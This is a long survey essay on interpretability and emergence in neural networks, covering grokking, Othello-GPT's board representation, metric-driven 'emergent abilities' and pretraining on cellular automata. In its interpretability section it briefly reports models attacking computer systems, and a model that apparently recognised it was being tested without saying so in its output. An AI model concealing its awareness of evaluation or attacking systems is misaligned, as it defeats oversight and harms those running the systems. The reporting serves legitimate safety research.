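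Weight decay can't be the whole explanation either. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other restraint on the weights, but *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks grokked under plain gradient descent. According to that work, a network first fits the examples with its initial features and develops better ones only later. Truong and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this because it covers only training with weight decay, but their mechanism is then one of several.

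*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that a model can learn a useful feature without yet reaching high test accuracy. In the simple model it analyses, the useful feature can have nearly the right weight while the remaining effects of fitting irrelevant details still keep test accuracy down. This resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition, although in this model it can happen without weight decay.

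The delay is also avoidable. It disappeared when Nanda and colleagues provided enough training examples. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports on a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient and makes networks grok more than 50 times faster. No theory yet covers all these cases.

### Explaining large models

Modular addition is an unusually easy case because it involves one task, one circuit and well-known mathematics. Nanda and colleagues still had to do a lot of manual work, and their measurements apply only to that task. A large language model has many more circuits, and for most of what it does there is no formula to look for.

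Researchers can also find mechanisms that are not there. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using standard methods, found that parts of its brain seemed to respond to social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe similar results in AI, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They argue that researchers should test every explanation against specific alternatives. The account of modular addition is convincing largely because it passed demanding tests, such as removing the ten directions.

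Two leading research groups have moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team, announced a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems on which the team can measure progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to focus mainly on breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

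One reason Lindsey gives is that safety work already depends on understanding what happens inside models. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less and inspecting their internal activity becomes more urgent. The team has also had to investigate real incidents in which models attacked computer systems. The change is evidence that full explanations are too slow for present needs, but it does not show that they are impossible, as Wolfram's argument would suggest they are.

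One way to inspect a model's internal activity is to translate it into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

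Training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, so nothing directly ensured that the descriptions were true, although other methods supported the findings. Even a correct description covers only what information a state contains, not how the network calculated it.

Work at Goodfire is more encouraging for the original programme. Researchers have long believed that most neurons in large networks each respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that this impression came mainly from flawed early models and weak tools. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of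 the neurons they studied.

Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things also make sense once researchers follow how they develop during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the theory a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on what counts as a single job.

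In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) says that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model increased the loss by only 2.9%. The critic expects some of the results to carry over to the leading companies' models, but points out that outsiders can't check this while the architectures are secret.

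If these findings hold up, they are evidence against the idea that training merely selects computations with no intelligible parts. But a list of what neurons respond to explains much less than Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, which let them replace most neurons with formulas while the network continued to work. Nobody has an explanation of a large model's whole computation that passes such a test.

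### Rules that keep learning while the world runs

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network whose training had ended, but the neural cellular automata in Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) keep learning while the simulation runs. Several automata share one simulated world, and each adjusts its own weights by gradient descent. Each learns to grow and take space from the others.

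The lizard automaton had a fixed target picture. In the petri dish, a rule's success depends on the neighbouring automata, which also change, so a rule that spreads quickly may fail once its rivals have adapted. Sakana AI reports repeating cycles, territorial defence and spontaneous cooperation, and illustrates them with a video of several simulations.

"Cooperation" is an observer's interpretation of the pattern. Researchers could test this interpretation by removing one of two automata that appear to cooperate and checking whether the other grows less well. They would have to stop all learning during the test, or compare many runs, because otherwise the remaining automaton would begin to adapt to its partner's absence.

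## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger networks

The network that learned modular addition improved suddenly within a single training run, but the best-known jumps in language models appear when researchers compare networks of different sizes. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its average loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, text and computing power, following regular curves called scaling laws. Scores on particular tasks do not always improve as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples in which small models did no better than guessing, while models above a certain size did much better.

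Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the performance curve of the smaller models. Their definition compares several systems and considers only what those systems can do, whereas Bedau's weak emergence concerns how a property of one system follows from its parts.

The standard example is adding three-digit numbers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures from the early 2020s in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On another test, Word in Context, even the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but a model with 540 billion weights later did better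 than chance without any major change to either.

### A score that hides steady improvement

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are correct. If each token is independently correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰.

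| Chance that a token is correct | Chance that all ten are correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The all-or-nothing score stays near zero while the model makes most of its progress, then rises sharply. The model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

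In the general version, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights N, so that

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c is a constant and α is negative. An answer of L tokens then scores p^L, and the rise becomes sharper as L grows.

This reasoning removes the jump in the addition scores. If we assume for simplicity that every sum has three digits and that errors in them are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The second model is about twice as large as the first, and the third is more than 13 times as large as the second. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose by about 19 percentage points for the first doubling in size and by about 13 for each later one, so progress did not speed up.

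Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent there appeared under two measures. One requires an exact match. The other awards a point in a multiple-choice question only if the correct option gets the highest probability, so with two options a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from 0 to 1. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a two-option question squares the gap between 1 and the probability of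 the correct option. The researchers also produced apparently sudden abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and they had found six tasks where loss fell while accuracy was still flat. They thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the network size at which accuracy would rise.

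An all-or-nothing score often suits practical purposes, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer measure. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the finer measure lets people predict the rise. If it does, the ability is not emergent, however steep the curve.

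### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Some sudden improvements still appear when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small transformers.

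Some tasks also require a minimum network size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has at least a certain number of layers. So not every jump in ability comes from the way a test is scored, though the jumps in published tests may have a different cause from the one in this task.

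Most published curves rest on one training run per size, so chance could explain part of their shape. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of different random starting points. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that did badly. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size.

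Suppose a training run scores 90% if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the share of runs that succeed rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The average score rises evenly from 18% to 72%. But the most likely score for a single run is 0 at the two smallest sizes and 90% at the two largest, so anyone who trains one model per size will probably see the ability appear suddenly.

The two groups also remained separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The jump from failure to success is therefore real for each model, even though no particular size triggers it. No run with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some with three or more did.

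Because training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues instead erased the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with half a billion weights, retrained it 80 times and tested it on multiple-choice questions. When such questions made up 5% of the training data, nearly all the runs scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored about 25%, the level of guessing, or better. "Success" therefore meant mainly that a model had relearned to answer with one of the four letters. The experiment shows how a skill can appear at random, but it reveals little about harder abilities.

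Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the internal cause of sudden abilities in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved the weights throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next token should be 9. Some small models never learned this. All the models with at least 160 million weights learned it, but at different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version and the next.

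At the same moment, several attention units stopped spreading their weight almost evenly and began following clear patterns. One attended to the previous token, and another to the token it should copy. To test whether this change caused the new ability, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 units from the first saved version that could do the task and imposed them on the version saved just before it. The earlier version then performed almost as well as the later one. The task required both patterns, which may be why the ability appeared all at once.

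This is stronger evidence than a steep curve, because Baherwani and colleagues changed the suspected cause and produced the effect. But the evidence comes from short, simple tasks in models of up to 410 million weights, which is very small by 2026 standards. "Suddenly" here means within about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the usual interval between saved versions of the model.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes apparent jumps that a measure creates, transitions that become perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size, and the formation of a new mechanism. Continuous measures can rule out the first. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers do not yet know which of the other jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

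### Emergence as a change in internal organisation

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think that this debate concerns the wrong property. Fluid dynamics describes water without mentioning molecules, and nothing has to happen suddenly for that description to work. They reserve "emergence" for cases in which a system's behaviour depends on new coarse-grained variables inside it, a small number of quantities that make the details of single weights and activations unnecessary for prediction. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

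- scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind leads to a new internal organisation with a short description;
- criticality: the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation allows a new description;
- compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently;
- novel bases: the system acquires a new internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities;
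- generalisation: abilities that arose from one task help to solve others.

The network for modular addition arguably meets the third and fourth conditions, since it replaced 113 separate numbers with a few waves. A striking curve alone does not show that a network meets them. In double descent, for instance, the loss on new examples falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as evidence of emergence, because simple linear regression can show the same pattern.

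Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complicated behaviour through simple interactions, as when atoms form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system gets its complexity from a complicated environment, as brains and economies do. Language models are knowledge-in systems, because training adjusts each weight separately to fit an enormous amount of human writing. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a network, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call that ability emergent.

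The boundary between the two kinds of emergence is unclear. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include Turing patterns and memories like Hopfield's, because evolution has shaped the parts in living things. The same reaction in a laboratory dish would presumably count as knowledge-out, although the pattern forms in the same way. The label therefore depends more on where the parts came from than on how they work together.

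The distinction still matters in practice because a language model's correct answer may come from something similar in its training text, whereas a crystal's regular shape can't be copied from earlier examples. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that outward behaviour is not enough evidence of emergence in knowledge-in systems, and that researchers must identify both the macro variables and the mechanisms beneath them. Sudden improvement is not enough either, because a computer program also starts to work all at once when somebody adds the last missing piece. By this standard, the attention patterns in the Pythia models matter more than how quickly they appeared.

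Few studies of language models have looked for such variables. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tries to find macro variables that researchers can calculate from a model's activations and whose current values should be largely enough to predict their later ones.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-studied candidate is a small transformer that learned to continue games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as C5 or F4,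 with no description of the rules or the board.

In new games, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained the network again. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The board position is a natural coarse-grained variable for this task because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the position and the player to move determine which moves are legal. A network that tracked the position could discard the order of the moves.

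Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons could classify a square as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The error of linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, never fell below 20%.

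*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this is because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes using these categories reached 99.6% accuracy. Colour is harder to read because a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. This is the same exclusive-or that prevents a single threshold neuron from computing Rule 90.

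A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a different state for one square, and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were checked against the altered boards. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues achieved the same by adding a single direction, such as "mine", to the activations in each layer.

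Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended these results in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* by training seven different language models on Othello and finding similar board features in all of them. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers that learned several versions of the rules at once. Probes for the classic game could also alter the models' internal representation of the board in another version, even when the probes for the two versions were only moderately similar.

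High probe accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, since much of an Othello board is predictable without knowing which discs have flipped. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The claim that the network tracks the real board is best supported for the "mine" and "yours" categories.

Krakauer and colleagues call Othello-GPT a possible case of emergence through compression but see only weak evidence that the internal board causes the network's predictions. That seems too cautious, because the interventions cut the errors by more than 95%. There is better reason to doubt that the board is the only cause. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the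 network probably combines several methods.

### The bag of heuristics

Even if the network represents the board internally, the way it computes that board may have no short description. Jennifer Lin and three colleagues reached this conclusion in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). One of the rules they found applies when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. A neuron then shifts the network's record of the three squares after A4 towards "theirs". This is wrong if one of the two occupied squares belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the error. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

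They also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Single neurons in three of the eight layers could detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network applies many independent local rules, although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. Short decision rules accounted for most of the variation in the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their rules, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. They also switched off the neurons for one pattern. For moves away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move that this pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared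 with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what the rules describe, but the small share of such large drops suggests that other mechanisms also contribute.

A list of local rules may still describe an algorithm. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' report pointed out that a simple procedure can look like many unrelated checks when a machine does all the checks in parallel. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves. The ReLU network that computes an automaton's rule with one detector for each 1 in the rule table also looks like a bag of heuristics, even though the rule may fit in a sentence.

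The objection weakens the case for compression, because thousands of separate rules are much less compact than one short rule. The board can still be a useful macro variable, even if the network computes it untidily. The evidence for the remaining conditions is mixed. The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" are a plausible new basis. The test without C5 openings shows that the network can generalise to new games, but not that it can generalise to a new task. The original experiment used a single size of network and did not examine scaling or criticality.

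### What performance can settle

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but it can't adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less", which means solving a wide range of problems quickly and with few resources by applying a few ideas from one field to another. In 2025 they regarded emergent intelligence as unproven for language models. Several abilities that people had called emergent had turned out to be fragile, and since developers rarely disclose their training data, that data might have included similar examples.

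Two mathematical results from 2026 partly answer this doubt. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Models couldn't have copied either proof from a textbook, because none contained one, so the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat familiar examples. Credit for the method behind the Navier–Stokes proof is still in dispute.

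They are less informative about efficiency. If all the agents worked the whole time, the search took about 100 years of agent time, but mathematicians had also spent many working lives on the problem. A fair comparison would need to include the effort both sides spent on ideas that failed, and to establish whether the agents applied a few ideas to many problems or tried a vast number of separate ones. The finished proof does not contain that information.

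Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a correct answer does not reveal how a network is organised. For example, one network can compute Rule 90 with a separate detector for each of the four neighbourhoods that lead to a black cell, and another can compute it with two neurons that add up the neighbours. Both are right for every possible input, so testing their outputs cannot tell them apart. However, only the second uses the number of black neighbours as an internal variable.

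Larger networks can perform well despite having a poor internal model. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues with a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The network sometimes accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and encode a board that a probe can read, while probably relying on memorised statistics of typical games.

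A network's behaviour can rule out some explanations. Othello-GPT, for example, almost always played legal moves in games that opened with C5, even when its training data contained no such games, so it wasn't just recalling whole games from memory. Researchers can choose among the remaining explanations by changing the suspected variable inside the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They did this with Othello-GPT's board and Pythia's attention patterns, but nobody has published a comparable test for the models that found the proofs of 2026.

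## What language models learn from automata

Krakauer and colleagues argue that language models get their complexity from the human writing they learn from. One way to test how much depends on that writing is to train models instead on the output of a cellular automaton, which contains no words or facts. Several groups have done this with transformers and checked whether the training helped with reasoning problems, chess or ordinary text.

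### Training on a single rule

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on different elementary automata. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps from random starting rows and cut out windows of 60 steps by 100 cells. Each copy had to predict the next row or, in another version, the row five steps ahead.

The researchers then froze the model's inner layers and trained only new input and output layers for other tasks. Squares changed colour in a fixed order in an easy reasoning task, while shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time in a hard one. The other tasks were to predict moves in strong players' chess games and the best moves in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps.

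Zhang and colleagues mainly measured a rule's complexity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the different substrings in its output. They also used file compression, two measures of how fast small differences or information spread, and Wolfram's four classes. Models trained on more complex output tended to learn the other tasks faster. The correlation between complexity and learning speed was 0.73 for easy reasoning, 0.39 for hard reasoning and 0.63 for Nim. For chess, the correlation between complexity and final accuracy was 0.44.

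Models trained on class 4 rules did best at chess, while models trained on some chaotic class 3 rules (105, 146 and 150) did poorly at chess and hard reasoning. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity, which they linked to Langton's edge of chaos.

The evidence for such a peak depends on a few chaotic rules, so it is weaker than the evidence that models learn little from very simple rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chaotic rules are too random to learn from, but this is doubtful for at least two of them. Rule 150 adds three cells modulo 2 and can be solved with algebra, and Rule 105 always gives the opposite state to Rule 150. Both may instead be hard to learn by gradient descent, because changing any one of the three cells always changes the result.

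A model can predict the next row of any elementary automaton from the current row and an eight-entry table. But models trained on more complex rules gave more attention to the ten most recent rows, though this does not prove that they needed the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that using earlier rows, a more complicated solution than necessary, is what helps the models on other tasks. Shuffling the rows made the models learn the easy task much more slowly, so how the rows develop over time matters.

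### What a limited observer can learn

It is puzzling that a model should learn more from one eight-entry table than from another, because in standard information theory a deterministic process cannot add information. A million rows of an automaton contain hardly more information than the rule and the first row, since a short program can reproduce them all. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this reasoning assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

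Their alternative considers only programs that run within a time limit T and assign a probability to every possible dataset X. Among these, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure the limited observer can use, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random.

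Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. So does the output of a cryptographic random-number generator, because an observer with limited time cannot tell it from coin flips, even though a short program produces it. An endlessly repeating 0101 has little of either.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per token to 0.6 over ten million tokens, the area is ½ × 0.4 × 10,000,000 = 2 million bits. The area is small if the loss never falls or if it falls almost immediately.

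In one experiment, language models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly, then stops | low | low |
| 30 | does not fall | high | low |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so 48 steps only shift the row 48 places. The models could learn nothing from Rule 30. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide, and a model can learn to predict them approximately without computing every step.

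Finzi and colleagues also compared models that predicted the final row of Rule 54 directly with models that wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Above a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Knowledge of the moving patterns is thus most useful to an observer without enough computing power to run the rule.

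This leads to a definition of emergence that depends on the observer. Suppose one observer has far more computing time than another. A system is "epiplexity-emergent" if the difference in the structure they find in a single step stays bounded as the system grows, but over many steps the observer with less time needs more and more extra structure. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

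The theory explains the results of Zhang and colleagues less well than one might expect. Their models learned more useful things from predicting one step than from predicting five, yet for every rule the shortest program that predicts one step is an eight-entry table. The differences in what models learned from different rules must therefore come partly from the programs gradient descent finds, which need not be the shortest.

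High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for other tasks. In a test with chess games, placing the final board before the moves increased epiplexity. The resulting model was better at evaluating positions but no better at solving chess puzzles.

### A new rule for every sequence

A model trained on a single automaton can store its rule in the weights. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, prevented this by using a new rule for every sequence:

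1. **Rule.** A small neural network with about 600 random weights turns each cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood into one of ten states. Unlike the network that grows the lizard, it never undergoes training.
2. **Run.** The rule starts from a random grid of 12 by 12 cells whose opposite edges are joined.
3. **Filter.** The program gzip compresses the run. Lee and colleagues keep the run only if the compressed file is more than half the original size, which removes patterns that freeze or repeat.
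4. **Tokens.** Each grid is cut into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells, and each of the 10⁴ possible blocks is a token. With a start and an end marker, a grid takes 38 tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 grids.

A transformer then learns to predict the next token. Different grids can follow the same grid under different rules, so the model has to infer the current rule from the earlier grids. Twenty-seven grids contain 26 × 144 = 3,744 cell updates, but there are a billion possible neighbourhoods, so looking up what happened to an identical neighbourhood is not enough unless the pattern is very repetitive. Lee and colleagues think this is good preparation for text, where a model also has to work out regularities from what it has read so far.

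After 164 million automaton tokens, the researchers replaced the input and output layers and trained the whole model on text. They compared this warm-up with equally long ones on brackets and on two collections of web text, C4 and FineWeb-Edu. The bracket sequences came from a Dyck language, in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. For models with 1.6 billion weights, the final perplexities were:

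| Warm-up | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

A warm-up on automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. A model with 3 billion weights, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, also improved by 6%, and it reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster. The automata warm-up also beat a text warm-up with ten times as many tokens. That is a weak comparison, because the text warm-ups in the table gave no improvement on web text over no warm-up.

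The results on reasoning tests were mixed. The scores below are the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in the given number of attempts, with an adjustment for guessing in BigBench-Lite:

| Test | Attempts | No warm-up | Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 32 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| BigBench-Lite (mixed reasoning) | 1 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
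| BigBench-Lite | 2 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| BigBench-Lite | 4 | 25.9 | 36.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| HumanEval | 32 | 13.9 | 13.8 |

The large gain on BigBench-Lite appears only with several attempts, so the model may have given more varied answers without becoming more reliable. A warm-up on FineWeb-Edu also reached 33.5% with four attempts, so most of this gain does not require automata. On GSM8K, the difference between automata and brackets was not statistically significant.

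### Which layers carry the benefit

Lee and colleagues reset parts of the model to random weights after the warm-up to find out which parts held the benefit. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. Keeping the warm-up weights in the other main layers, which process each token separately, slightly hurt later training on web text and made little difference for code.

After the warm-up on automata, attention units like those that let Pythia models continue a repeated sequence were 22 times as common as in random networks. Ordinary text training also produces such units, so the warm-up may only make them appear earlier.

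The best level of complexity for the automaton runs depended on the later training data. Runs that gzip compressed to more than 50% of their original size worked best for web text, and runs that compressed to 30–40% worked best for code. Web text is also less compressible than code, shrinking to 60–70% of its original size compared with 32% for code. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest matching the complexity of the automata to that of the target data.

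That is a plausible guide, but gzip cannot distinguish structure from randomness, and pure noise compresses worst. Automata with only two states produced simpler data, yet as the researchers added more tokens, this data kept improving results on web text after the gains from automata with ten or fifteen states had levelled off.

### Brackets and sorting

Formal languages, another simple source of training data, can also help language models. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, had already trained models on formal languages before training them on English, Japanese and Basque. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that a model with a billion weights needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss if it was first trained on formal languages. Attention units acquired in this warm-up remained crucial for the model's performance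 on grammar tests.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models briefly on data generated by simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. The models then reached the same loss as models without this warm-up, using 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Rule 110 as training data for small transformers, and its effects varied by task. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% in adding numbers written backwards, but fell from 83% to 77% in sorting and stayed near 11% in recalling an item from a list. Training on brackets raised accuracy in that recall task from about 10% to 98%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on complex data produces a single general ability.

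The two groups also disagree about which layers carry the benefit. For natural language, Jiang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the layers that process tokens separately, while attention mattered more for pure code. The groups used different warm-up data, so the useful layers may depend on that data as well as on the target domain.

### A better starting point?

Two experiments suggest that most of a warm-up's benefit comes from how it arranges the weights rather than from their size. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and most of the benefit disappeared. Lee and colleagues gave a new model random weights with the same basic statistics as those from the warm-up. Its perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 without a warm-up and 16.32 with the full one.

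These controls show that the arrangement of the weights matters, but they don't show that the model without a warm-up started from well-chosen weights. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found that the warm-up on automata gave a gain of 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the random starting values in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer gave an advantage.

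Stern and colleagues did not adjust the amount of automaton data to the new starting values in that test. In further experiments, they tuned each method separately. Automata and brackets still helped with only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit disappeared with a billion tokens and the best starting values. When the warm-up and the text shared a fixed amount of computation, the warm-up never lowered the final loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on them repeatedly worked better than using part of the computation for automata.

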